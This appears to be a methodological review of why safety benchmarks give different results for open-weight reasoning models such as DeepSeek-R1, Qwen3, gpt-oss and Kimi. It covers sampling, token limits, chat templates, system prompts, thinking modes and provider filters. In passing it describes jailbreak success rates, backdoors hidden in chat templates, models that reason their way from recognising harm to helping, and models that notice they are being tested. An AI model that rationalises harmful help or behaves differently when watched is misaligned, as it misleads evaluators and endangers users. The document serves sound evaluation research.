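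Inconsistent judging can't explain the change, because the judge's five votes were unanimous 98.7% of the time. At most one in 100 responses was identical in both runs, and the rest typically matched for their first 400 to 500 characters before diverging. Latif and colleagues think the likely cause is rounding. A computer processing many requests at once can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result. This occasionally changes the most likely next word, and everything after that word can then change too.

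Long reasoning traces probably make repeated runs differ more, since a tiny difference has more text over which to grow. When Latif and colleagues repeated a greedy test of the non-reasoning OLMo model, more than half of the responses were identical, and the unsafe rates changed by less than a point (from 3.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench, and from 5.4% to 4.8% on AILuminate). Four models from one small family are weak evidence about Kimi or gpt-oss, but a gap of two or three points from a single run of a few hundred requests is not very reliable.

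The remedy is to draw several responses per request and average them, which is different from counting the best of them. DeepSeek recommends this for R1. Averaging has limits, because the variance of a request's average score has two parts:

variance of *p* across requests + (1/K) × average of *p*(1 − *p*).

More responses per request shrink only the part that contains K. The other part comes from the choice of requests, and only more requests can reduce it. Eight responses to each of 200 requests give more information than 200 independent responses, but usually less than 1,600. The same applies to the 1,500 jailbreak attempts per model in *ForesightSafety Bench*, if they were five attacks on each of 300 requests.

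### Answers that never arrive

A response can also end before it reaches an answer. The audit by Latif and colleagues limited local reasoning models to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 765 of AILuminate's 1,200 requests (63.8%), and 140 of those answers were unsafe.

The unsafe rate depends on how the 435 missing answers are counted. Leaving them out gives 18.3%, counting them all as safe gives 11.7%, and counting them all as unsafe gives 47.9%. Latif and colleagues leave them out and report the share of requests answered, pointing out that a missing answer isn't a refusal.

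How testers count missing answers can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered every request and had an unsafe rate of 15.5%. VibeThinker-3B, which is built on Qwen2.5-3B, looks less safe than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct if missing answers are left out and safer if they count as safe. A tester who set a tight token limit and counted every unfinished response as safe could make almost any reasoning model look harmless.

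Greedy decoding may add to the problem. In the second greedy run, the original VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to 145 of the 200 requests (72.5%), compared with 97% of responses at a temperature of 0.6. The judge was instructed to mark a cut-off response as safe if it contained nothing harmful so far, which may partly explain why the unsafe rate was 10.0% in the greedy run and 15.4% in the other test. The unfinished responses fit the developers' warnings about endless repetition, though other settings may also have differed between the two tests. Despite its own developer's warning, Qwen3 answered at least 98% of requests at every size tested with greedy decoding and its reasoning trace on.

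The same audit treated commercial models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran with a limit of 1,024 tokens and returned an empty response to 115 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. The audit counted these empty responses as safe but excluded the open models' unfinished responses. This had little effect on GPT-5.5's score, because few of its responses were unsafe.

Among the models compared here, Kimi K3 is probably the most affected by token limits, since it always writes a reasoning trace and defaults to its maximum effort. A limit that is long enough for gpt-oss at low effort could cut off many of K3's responses, and a test that counted those responses as safe would inflate K3's safety score.

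## How much do system prompts and chat templates matter?

Two testers can run the same weights at the same temperature on the same requests and still send the model different text, because the chat template puts markers around each request and may add a system prompt that the tester never wrote. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an ordinary change of system prompt moves refusal rates by several percentage points, which is enough to produce the smallest gaps between these model families but not the largest.

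### What each template does

| Model | System prompt and related settings | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek advises against a system prompt | The tester should add the marker that opens the trace |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Supports a system prompt | No added marker needed |
| QwQ-32B | No advice on the model card | The template adds the opening marker and drops earlier traces |
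| Qwen3 | The template or a tag in the prompt switches reasoning on or off | Users should drop earlier traces |
| gpt-oss | The system prompt also sets reasoning effort | Separate channels for trace and answer; users should drop earlier traces |
| Kimi K3 | Effort of low, high or max, with max as the default | Always on; users must send earlier traces back |

DeepSeek asked R1 users to follow its recommended settings, including in benchmarks. It says its own app ran the original R1 with no system prompt and used fixed prompts only for uploaded files and web searches. The app's short system prompt for R1-0528 contains no safety instruction, so any refusals in the app come from the weights or a filter.

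Qwen warns that QwQ's replies may lack the marker that opens the reasoning trace, because the chat template already supplies it. A program that finds the trace by looking for a pair of markers could miss it and pass the whole response to the judge as the answer. The judge would then assess QwQ's trace and answer together, but only the answers of other models.

A model may receive a system prompt even when the tester leaves it blank. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) lists the templates of three families of small open models. Qwen 2.5's original template has a default line that names the model and Alibaba Cloud and describes the model as a helpful assistant. Llama 3.2's template includes the current date, so the model receives slightly different text each day for the same test. Gemma 2's template has no place for a system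 prompt.

### Running a model without its template

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversations formatted with its chat template. Without the template's markers, a harmful request looks like ordinary text, which the model may continue instead of answering. In principle, this could make the model look less safe, because it no longer treats the text as a request it should refuse, or safer, because its output is too garbled to help anyone.

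In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that presents a harmful request as artwork for criticism. To see whether the chat template affected their results, they bypassed it on Gemma 4 31B, a Google open-weight model. About 77% of the replies were degenerate, compared with 0.3% with the template. Guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, still scored the degenerate replies as unsafe, so the team could not estimate the template's effect on safety.

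Template errors can distort comparisons between developers. If a tester uses one generic template for every model, the model whose own format differs most from it may produce the most nonsense, which a judge may record as help with a harmful request. Reading a sample of each model's responses would catch a failure as large as Gemma's, but would be much less likely to catch a subtle error, such as a missing marker that leaves R1's trace empty on some requests.

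A template can also contain safety instructions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) is mainly about attackers who hide instructions in a template, but it also tests templates as a defence. It tested one model from each family on a public collection of jailbreaks, using a plain set-up, a safety-oriented system prompt, a safety-oriented template, and both together. Using both raised the refusal rate on malicious prompts by 12.5% on average. Whoever publishes a template can therefore make a model look safer or less safe without changing its weights. This matters for open-weight models because other people often repackage them. A published comparison should identify the template file as well as the model.

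### Refusing more or judging better

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests depends on both how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. Signal detection theory measures these separately, using two refusal rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate, *FA*, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

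The theory treats each request as having a score for how harmful it seems to the model, which refuses everything above a threshold. The scores of safe requests form one bell curve. The scores of unsafe requests form another with the same width and a higher centre. Discriminability, written *d*′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are

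*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more of everything.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its *d*′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and its *c* is 0. A stricter system prompt lowers the threshold without moving the two curves. The table shows the effect at several thresholds.

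| Unsafe requests refused | Unsafe requests not refused | Safe requests refused | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 18% | −0.36 |
| 99% | 1% | 41% | −1.04 |

Moving from the second row to the third halves the failure rate on a test containing only harmful requests, but the model is no better at recognising harm and now refuses almost one in five safe requests.

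A harmful-only test can also rank a model with better judgement below one with worse judgement. A model with a *d*′ of 3.5 that refuses 90% of unsafe requests would wrongly refuse only about 1% of safe ones, but the test would rank it below the model in the third row.

Adding safe requests to the test helps only if some of them are easy to mistake for harmful ones. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, no model refused any of the benign requests under any set-up. The safety instructions may not have made the models overcautious, or the requests may have been so plainly harmless that even a much stricter model would have answered them. XSTest, a public benchmark, is more useful because its safe requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, look sensitive.

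### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this method to find out which of the two quantities a system prompt changes. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones added when to apply it, and the clearest also included instructions for uncertain cases. They also tested the models without a system prompt.

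Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered samples of only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

The table below gives each factor's partial η², which is the variation the factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the values for different factors need not add up to 1.

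| Factor | Discriminability (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Both *d*′ and the criterion depended most on the choice of model. System prompts mostly moved the criterion, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that told the model to answer and 0.302 under prompts that told it to refuse. All 13 models shifted in that direction. Clearer prompts also produced more refusals, lowering the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while average *d*′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Prompt family had a small effect on *d*′, which was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts, although the direction of such differences varied between models.

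For a model with a *d*′ of 2.37, close to the average, the formulas and these numbers give refusal rates for unsafe requests of about 74% with an "answer" prompt and 81% with a "refuse" prompt. The rates for safe requests are about 4% and 7%.

The small samples for the proprietary models don't seem to drive the main result. Among the ten open-weight models alone, prompt family had a partial η² of 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for *d*′. On the 28 requests that all 13 models answered, the values were 0.215 and 0.060. The scores of individual proprietary models are much less reliable, because only eight of those 28 requests were unsafe. Gemini's *d*′ of 4.08, the highest of all, is weak evidence of how it would do on the full set.

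The labels are a weaker part of the study. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, classified the responses without seeing the requests. In a sample of 105 responses, all from the proprietary models, its final labels matched one human rater's on 72. Gupta and Tanwisuth also count only plain refusals as refusals, so a model that declines a harmful request and offers a safe alternative is scored as not refusing. This lowers the *d*′ of any model trained to redirect people.

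The 13 models did not include QwQ, Kimi, gpt-oss or R1 itself. The closest were Qwen3.6-35B, with its reasoning turned off, and two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. It is reasonable to expect system prompts to shift the criterion more than discriminability in the five families compared here, but this is an extrapolation.

### Could system prompts explain the reported gaps?

On the FlagEval team's direct requests, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful help 1.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-0528 did so 30.0% of the time. If every other response counts as a refusal, they refused 98.3% and 70.0% of the requests, a gap of 1.60 on the *z* scale. If the two models had the same *d*′, the whole gap would have to come from a difference in criterion.

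Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages suggest that system prompts can't explain the gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss. The strictest and most permissive prompt families were 0.25 apart, and the clearest and vaguest prompts were 0.14 apart. These differences add up to 0.39, about a quarter of the gap. Suppose the FlagEval team had given R1-0528 the most permissive kind of prompt and gpt-oss the strictest. Switching R1-0528 to the strict kind would lower its unsafe rate from 30.0% to about 18%, still 16 percentage points above gpt-oss. The same correction would lower Qwen3-Next-80B's rate from 5.8% to about 2.5%, which is one more unsafe response out of 120 than gpt-oss gave.

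These are averages over models that don't include R1-0528 or gpt-oss, and either could be more sensitive to prompts than average. The estimate also covers only plain requests and ordinary instructions, not system prompts written to disable a model's refusals.

Ruling out the system prompt doesn't show that gpt-oss has better judgement, because its weights could make it stricter. If R1-0528 wrongly refuses 1% of safe but sensitive requests, a gpt-oss that is no better at telling harmful requests from safe ones (the same *d*′) would refuse about 24% of them. Running both models on XSTest's safe prompts would settle this. The answer matters to anyone who wants to credit OpenAI's training with teaching the model to recognise harm, though it may not matter to someone worried only about misuse.

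#### Scores that reward more than refusal

System prompts can have larger effects on scores that measure the quality of a refusal. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.5 27B on 500 requests about suicide, weapons, drugs, violence and sexual crimes, once with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and once with a long prompt that set out a supportive four-part refusal. A judge scored whether the model refused, used a recognised psychological technique, referred the person to outside help and stayed relevant. The average score was 71.85 out of 100 with the short prompt and 92.03 with the long one.

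The long prompt told the model to do almost exactly what the judge rewarded, so some gain was nearly certain, and the 20-point gain doesn't mean that harmful help fell by 20 points. The result still matters for composite scores such as *SafeRBench*'s, which gives credit for steering people towards a safe alternative. Qwen3-235B led DeepSeek-R1 by less than 3 points on that score, and a system prompt that encourages redirection could plausibly change either model's score by more than that.

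#### The same prompt has different effects on different models

A shared system prompt can also favour the models that follow system prompts most closely. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to turn 20 open-weight models into 21 narrow assistants, with lists of allowed and forbidden topics. It then sent each assistant 3,351 off-topic exam questions, first plainly and then disguised as on-topic ones. Most questions were harmless, so the test measures obedience to the system prompt, not refusal of harmful requests.

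| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5% | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |

In English, Qwen3-235B followed its instructions far better than either gpt-oss model on plain off-topic questions, but slightly worse when the questions were disguised. When Lei and colleagues added text that pointed the model back to its system prompt, refusals of off-topic questions rose by 41% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 27% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

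If this carries over to harmful requests, adding "refuse requests that could cause harm" to every model's system prompt would help Qwen3 more than gpt-oss on plain requests and narrow the gap between them. The effect may well be different for harmful requests, since gpt-oss already refuses nearly all of them without being told.

### Identical settings or recommended ones?

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* used identical settings, with "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt for every model except Gemma 2. It kept the prompt the same because an attack built under one system prompt gives inconsistent results when tested under another. Gao and colleagues instead used recommended settings in *SafeRBench*, as DeepSeek asks testers to do.

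Testing models with identical settings shows which one gives less harmful help under one set of instructions. A company needs to know this if it has already written its system prompt and is choosing a model to use with it. Identical settings also prevent a developer's model from looking safer only because its default prompt is stricter.

Testing each model with its developer's recommended settings better shows what ordinary users will experience, and it avoids using a format the model seldom saw in training. Any safety gap between models then reflects both their weights and their recommended prompts. The results are less relevant to deliberate misuse, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can delete a safety prompt in seconds. To study that risk, a tester should leave safety instructions out for every model.

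Identical settings can put one model at a much greater disadvantage than another. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran their open-weight models at a temperature of 0 with a limit of 512 tokens per response, and nearly all their tests used a system prompt. DeepSeek advises against both system prompts and greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) for the two models trained on R1's outputs, and its own tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Those two models had the lowest *d*′ of the 13, at 1.18 and 0.98. The model that scored 0.98 was built from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.29.

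Training on R1's outputs may have badly damaged the Llama model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. But a 512-token limit probably cut off many reasoning traces before the model reached a refusal, and an unfinished trace would usually count as a failure to refuse. For example, a model that refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones has a *d*′ of about 2.3. If the limit cuts off 60% of its responses before any refusal, those rates fall to 32% and 3%, and *d*′ falls to about 1.4. The low scores could therefore come from the weights, the settings or both.

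Recommended settings have their own problems. The QwQ model card has no advice on system prompts, and DeepSeek reversed its advice between two versions of R1. Developers also choose most of these settings to improve performance on tasks such as maths, and they may have no effect on refusals or make them less reliable.

Instead of choosing one design, testers could run each model with its developer's recommended prompt, with no system prompt, and with one neutral prompt shared by all the models. This takes three times as many runs as a single design, but far fewer than testing 73 configurations. If one model scores as safer than another in all three, that ranking doesn't depend on which design the testers chose. Currently, readers usually can't tell which design a study used.

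## Does reasoning effort or thinking mode explain the gaps?

Turning a model's reasoning trace on or off can change its safety score more than an ordinary change of system prompt. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, the April 2025 version of Qwen3-235B gave harmful help on 12.5% of direct requests with the trace off and 30.0% with it on. Its gap to gpt-oss-120b is therefore much smaller with the trace off, though it doesn't disappear. The same switch made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.1 on those requests.

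### Why Qwen3 allows a clean test

Of the five families, only Qwen3 lets testers turn reasoning off, and only in some versions. The other four offer at most a choice of effort level, though DeepSeek's later V3.1 can run with or without reasoning.

If a model has a switch for thinking mode, a tester can run the same weights with thinking on and off. The base model, pretraining data and safety training are then identical, so none of them can cause a difference between the two scores.

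Comparisons between different weights don't have this advantage. Latif and colleagues tested two branches of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model, one trained to think and one not. The finished thinking branch's unsafe rate was 3.7 points higher on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points higher on AILuminate. But the branches also had different training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, had a similar problem with two small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Reasoning can't be turned off in these models, so Yang used ordinary Llama and Qwen2.5 models as the non-thinking comparison.

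Even with Qwen3, the recommended temperature changes slightly with the mode, but probably by too little to affect refusals much.

### The same weights with thinking on and off

The table shows unsafe rates from three studies that ran the same weights in both modes. The rates from Latif and colleagues cover final answers only.

| Model | Requests | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points | Source |
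|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Direct | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 | Latif and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Direct | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 | Latif and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Direct | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 | Latif and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | Latif and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | WildJailbreak | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 | Mao and colleagues |
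| Qwen3-32B | WildJailbreak | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B (April) | Direct | 12.5% | 30.0% | +17.5 | *FlagEval Findings Report* |
| Qwen3-235B (April) | Jailbreak | 56.2% | 63.5% | +7.3 | *FlagEval Findings Report* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Direct | 28.3% | 26.7% | −1.6 | *FlagEval Findings Report* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Jailbreak | 34.4% | 25.0% | −9.4 | *FlagEval Findings Report* |

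Thinking raised the unsafe rate in every Qwen3 row. Latif and colleagues found the rise statistically significant at the three smaller sizes, but not at 8 billion parameters (p = 0.0535). The direction was mostly the same with other judges. SORRY-Bench's own judge recorded more compliance at all four sizes when thinking was on, and a safety grade based on Llama Guard 2 got worse at three of them.

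The middle rows come from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested three larger Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection and used Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent, the rise is about seven standard errors for the 32-billion-parameter model but only about two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

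The judge could also explain the smaller rise, in the 14-billion model. In the audit by Eiras and colleagues, a change of style alone raised Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate by 6 points. If thinking changed the style of Qwen3's answers by as much, the extra false alarms would add about 4 points. That is more than the 14-billion model's whole rise, but it would not account for the 32-billion model's 10.6-point rise.

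The choice of prompts matters about as much as the thinking mode. In a separate test with 250 WildJailbreak prompts, Mao and colleagues measured 35.2% for the unmodified 32-billion-parameter model, apparently with thinking on, compared with 41.5% on the larger set.

The largest effect is for Qwen3-235B on the FlagEval team's direct requests, where unsafe responses rose from 15 to 36 out of 120. They rose from 3 to 10 out of 20 on cybercrime, and from 5 to 10 each on weapons and misinformation. The paired test from the section on sampling gives a p-value of at most 0.005 no matter how the unsafe responses overlap between the two modes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance can't be ruled out for either model's change on the jailbreak queries.

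Later Qwen3 releases don't show the same pattern on direct requests. The July 2025 thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-235B scored within a point of each other. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B was safer than the non-thinking version on direct requests (5.8% against 10.0%) and much safer on jailbreaks (4.2% against 28.1%). Qwen released these as separate models, so the weights are no longer the same across modes, but the results suggest that thinking need not make a Qwen model less safe if the training is different.

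Whether thinking makes a model more or less safe can depend on the type of request. With thinking on, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more harmful help on the direct requests (32.5%, versus 18.3% with thinking off) but much less on the jailbreaks (33.3% versus 75.0%). For the four smallest Qwen3 models, though, Yang found that thinking raised the success rate of jailbreaks in 29 of 32 comparisons.

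### Why *SafeRBench* found something different

Gao and colleagues found that thinking made Qwen3 riskier at 0.6 billion parameters, safer at middle sizes and riskier again at 235 billion. Their results match those of Latif and colleagues at the smallest size and the FlagEval rows at the largest, but the other studies found thinking neutral or harmful at middle sizes.

Differences in how the studies measured safety may explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues scored the risk of each answer from 0 to 3, while the other studies counted the share of answers that were unsafe. The average risk can fall even when the share of unsafe answers rises. Suppose a model gives 100 answers without thinking, of which 10 have a risk of 3, and 100 answers with thinking, of which 20 have a risk of 1. If all the other answers score 0, thinking raises the share of unsafe answers from 10% to 20% but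 lowers the average risk from 0.3 to 0.2.

Refusals also rose with thinking in the mid-sized models, which severity can't explain. But Gao and colleagues detected refusals by matching stock phrases, which works badly on Qwen3. With thinking on, 70% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers contained no stock refusal, although its average risk was only about 10% of the maximum. Many of those answers must have declined in other words or offered something harmless. If thinking makes a model refuse in more conventional language, phrase matching will record more refusals even when the model gives just as much harmful help.

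The prompts differ too. About a third of those from Gao and colleagues were low-risk. WildJailbreak's prompts are designed to get past refusals, and a model that reasons about an elaborate request has more material to justify answering it. In the test by Latif and colleagues, the effect on direct requests at 8 billion parameters was close enough to zero that a different prompt set and judge might show a small benefit.

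Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal at 235 billion parameters to a tendency in very capable models to help with everything, reinterpreting harmful requests as legitimate ones. They did not test this explanation against others. The 235-billion-parameter model might have had different safety training from the smaller ones. The July version is the same size but had much lower unsafe rates, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

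### gpt-oss at three effort levels

gpt-oss-120b hardly changed with effort in the FlagEval team's test:

| Effort | Direct requests, StrongREJECT | Jailbreak queries, StrongREJECT | Answers with enough detail for harm, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.7% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Medium | 1.7% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Low | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Low effort differs from the other two levels by a single answer on each measure, and the two differences point in opposite directions.

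The effort setting did change how well gpt-oss-120b performed on other tasks, but it did not visibly change how often the model gave harmful help. On tests of whether it followed formatting and wording instructions, the model scored 57.9% at low effort, 70.2% at medium and 71.5% at high. Its coding score rose from 20.0% at medium effort to 35.0% at high.

This doesn't prove that effort has no effect on safety, because a model that already refuses almost everything has little room to improve. If the true unsafe rates were 1.7% and 2.5%, a tester would need roughly 4,600 requests at each effort level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test that gpt-oss fails more often would be more informative. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports one on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, though it compares answers with and without a reasoning trace, not effort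 levels. The test used 2,500 harmful requests chosen to be difficult and 2,885 harmless ones, with 32 responses per request in each mode. Four classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal.

With thinking on, gpt-oss-20b refused more requests, including harmless ones, while Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more. Thinking therefore seems to widen the gap between gpt-oss and Qwen3, at least for these two small models. Ri and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they made the models think past their normal stopping point.

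### Does thinking improve the decision to refuse?

There is a good argument that reasoning effort should explain the gaps. A request's wording often doesn't make clear whether it is harmful. A model that writes out its reasoning can work out what the user wants, recall the relevant rule and check its planned answer before giving it. Extra reasoning improves answers in maths and coding, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to use it for safety decisions too.

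If the argument is right, thinking should make models less likely to answer harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Ri and colleagues found no model in which it did both. Thinking changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, and each model that improved on one kind of error got worse on the other. In the terms of the previous section, thinking mostly changed the criterion, not discriminability.

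They then looked for the point at which a model settles on refusing or complying. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final outcome from the model's hidden representation of the first word of the trace, which is the long list of numbers the model uses to represent that word. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the word itself did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's processing of the request, before it had written any reasoning.

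Being predictable isn't the same as being fixed, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone could predict that a model will refuse an openly murderous request, and this would be no sign of poor deliberation. So they also cut traces short. For each request they drew eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and drew eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the quantity

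4*q*(1 − *q*)

is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would average 0.875. The models averaged less than 0.2 after only a fifth of the trace, and the value fell further as the cut came later. A request with a 5% chance of refusal scores 0.19, so on average the outcome was close to settled.

This evidence is incomplete because eight answers from the 20% point could all agree with each other and still differ from the answers after the full trace. The comparison of modes partly addresses this, since at least 70% of requests kept the same usual outcome with no trace. But up to 30% did not, which is a lot when asking whether a reasoning setting can change a safety score.

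#### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning traces often look like real deliberation. Mao and colleagues found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed, the model first identified the request as harmful in its trace, then justified answering it. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. In more than half of these cases, the model decided a warning was enough, and in most of the others it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent. Two experts checked a sample of the automated labels and agreed closely with them.

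Most such reversals may not change the outcome, so they don't necessarily show that safety fails in the middle of the trace. Ri and colleagues took 500 requests, found the points where a trace swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and drew 100 final answers from just before and just after each swing. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text had swung.

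So when a model recognises harm in its trace and then reasons its way to helping, the trace may often describe a decision the model had already made. This has not been checked on R1, because the largest models in the study by Ri and colleagues are far smaller. The two findings could also both hold if training that rewarded finishing tasks made the model lean towards compliance from the start, and its reasoning then supplied a justification.

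Gao and colleagues argue that the turning point comes late, with risk concentrated near the end of the trace. They inferred this from correlations between scores for 19 models, without truncating any traces. Harmful details could easily appear late even if the outcome was settled early, since a model usually plans an answer before writing it out.

### How much of the gap remains

The FlagEval team's results make it possible to compare gpt-oss-120b at high effort with the same competitor in both modes:

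| Competitor | Requests | Gap with thinking on | Gap with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (April) | Direct | 28.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B (April) | Jailbreak | 63.5 points | 56.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Direct | 25.0 points | 26.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Jailbreak | 25.0 points | 34.4 points |

Turning off Qwen3-235B's reasoning trace removes about 60% of its gap with gpt-oss on direct requests and about 11% on jailbreaks. The remaining 10.8 points are too large to be due to chance on 120 requests, but they could come from judge error if the judge mislabelled 5.4% of responses and every error widened the gap. gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek V3.1 doesn't depend on the trace.

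Ri and colleagues found a much wider gap between smaller models. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the difficult harmful requests and gpt-oss-20b with 26.5%, on the same prompts and with the same judges. Thinking changed the outcome for at most 30% of either kind of request on any of the four models. If it changed 30% of these outcomes on Qwen3-8B, always towards compliance, that model's rate without thinking would still be about 57%, which is 30 points above gpt-oss-20b's rate with thinking. The gap would close only if thinking also changed 30% of the outcomes on gpt-oss-20b, always towards refusal.

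The same test helps show whether gpt-oss has better judgement or is just stricter. gpt-oss-20b refused 44.9% of the harmless requests and Qwen3-8B refused 6.0%. The signal detection formulas give a *d*′ of about 0.76 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.43 for Qwen3-8B, and criteria of −0.25 and 1.34. If Qwen3-8B kept its own *d*′ but became as strict as gpt-oss-20b, it would comply with about 32% of the harmful requests, and the 60-point gap would shrink to 5 or 6 points. The calculation is rough, since the rates average the votes of four classifiers and many of the harmless requests look suspicious, but it suggests that most of gpt-oss-20b's advantage on these prompts comes from refusing more requests of both kinds.

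Retraining produced a similar result. When Ri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safety reasoning that the model itself had generated, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 30.9% and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Both new rates are close to gpt-oss-20b's. A modest amount of extra safety training lowered Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance by about 56 points, several times the change from switching thinking on or off in any Qwen3 model in the fixed-weight tests.

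## Do hosting, provider filters and a model's recognition of tests change the result?

Two testers can use the same prompts, templates and reasoning settings and still test different systems, because one model name can refer to more than one. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts without the company's filter and to 4.3% with it. Few reported gaps between developers are that large. Whichever host the tester picks, some models also write in their reasoning traces that a prompt looks like a test, and they may answer differently as a result.

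### One name, several systems

A model's name can refer to weights the tester runs, a copy on a third-party host or the developer's own service. A host may add a filter and may also compress the weights to save memory.

A model's size often determines which of these options a tester uses. K3's weights, for example, take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, covers only selected tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

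UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed US models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most each model could do. When CAISI measured refusals for its GLM-5.2 assessment, it left the US models' filters on. Both choices suit their purpose, but the US results from the two tests come from different systems.

### How much DeepSeek's filter changes R1

DeepSeek's filter compares each user query with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model, with a prompt that sets out safety standards. V3's output determines whether the service retracts the answer.

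DeepSeek measured the effect on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and bare rejections, which included the filter's blocks. The company then repeated the test with questions attached to jailbreak instructions drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

| System | Unsafe, direct | Rejected, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
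|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
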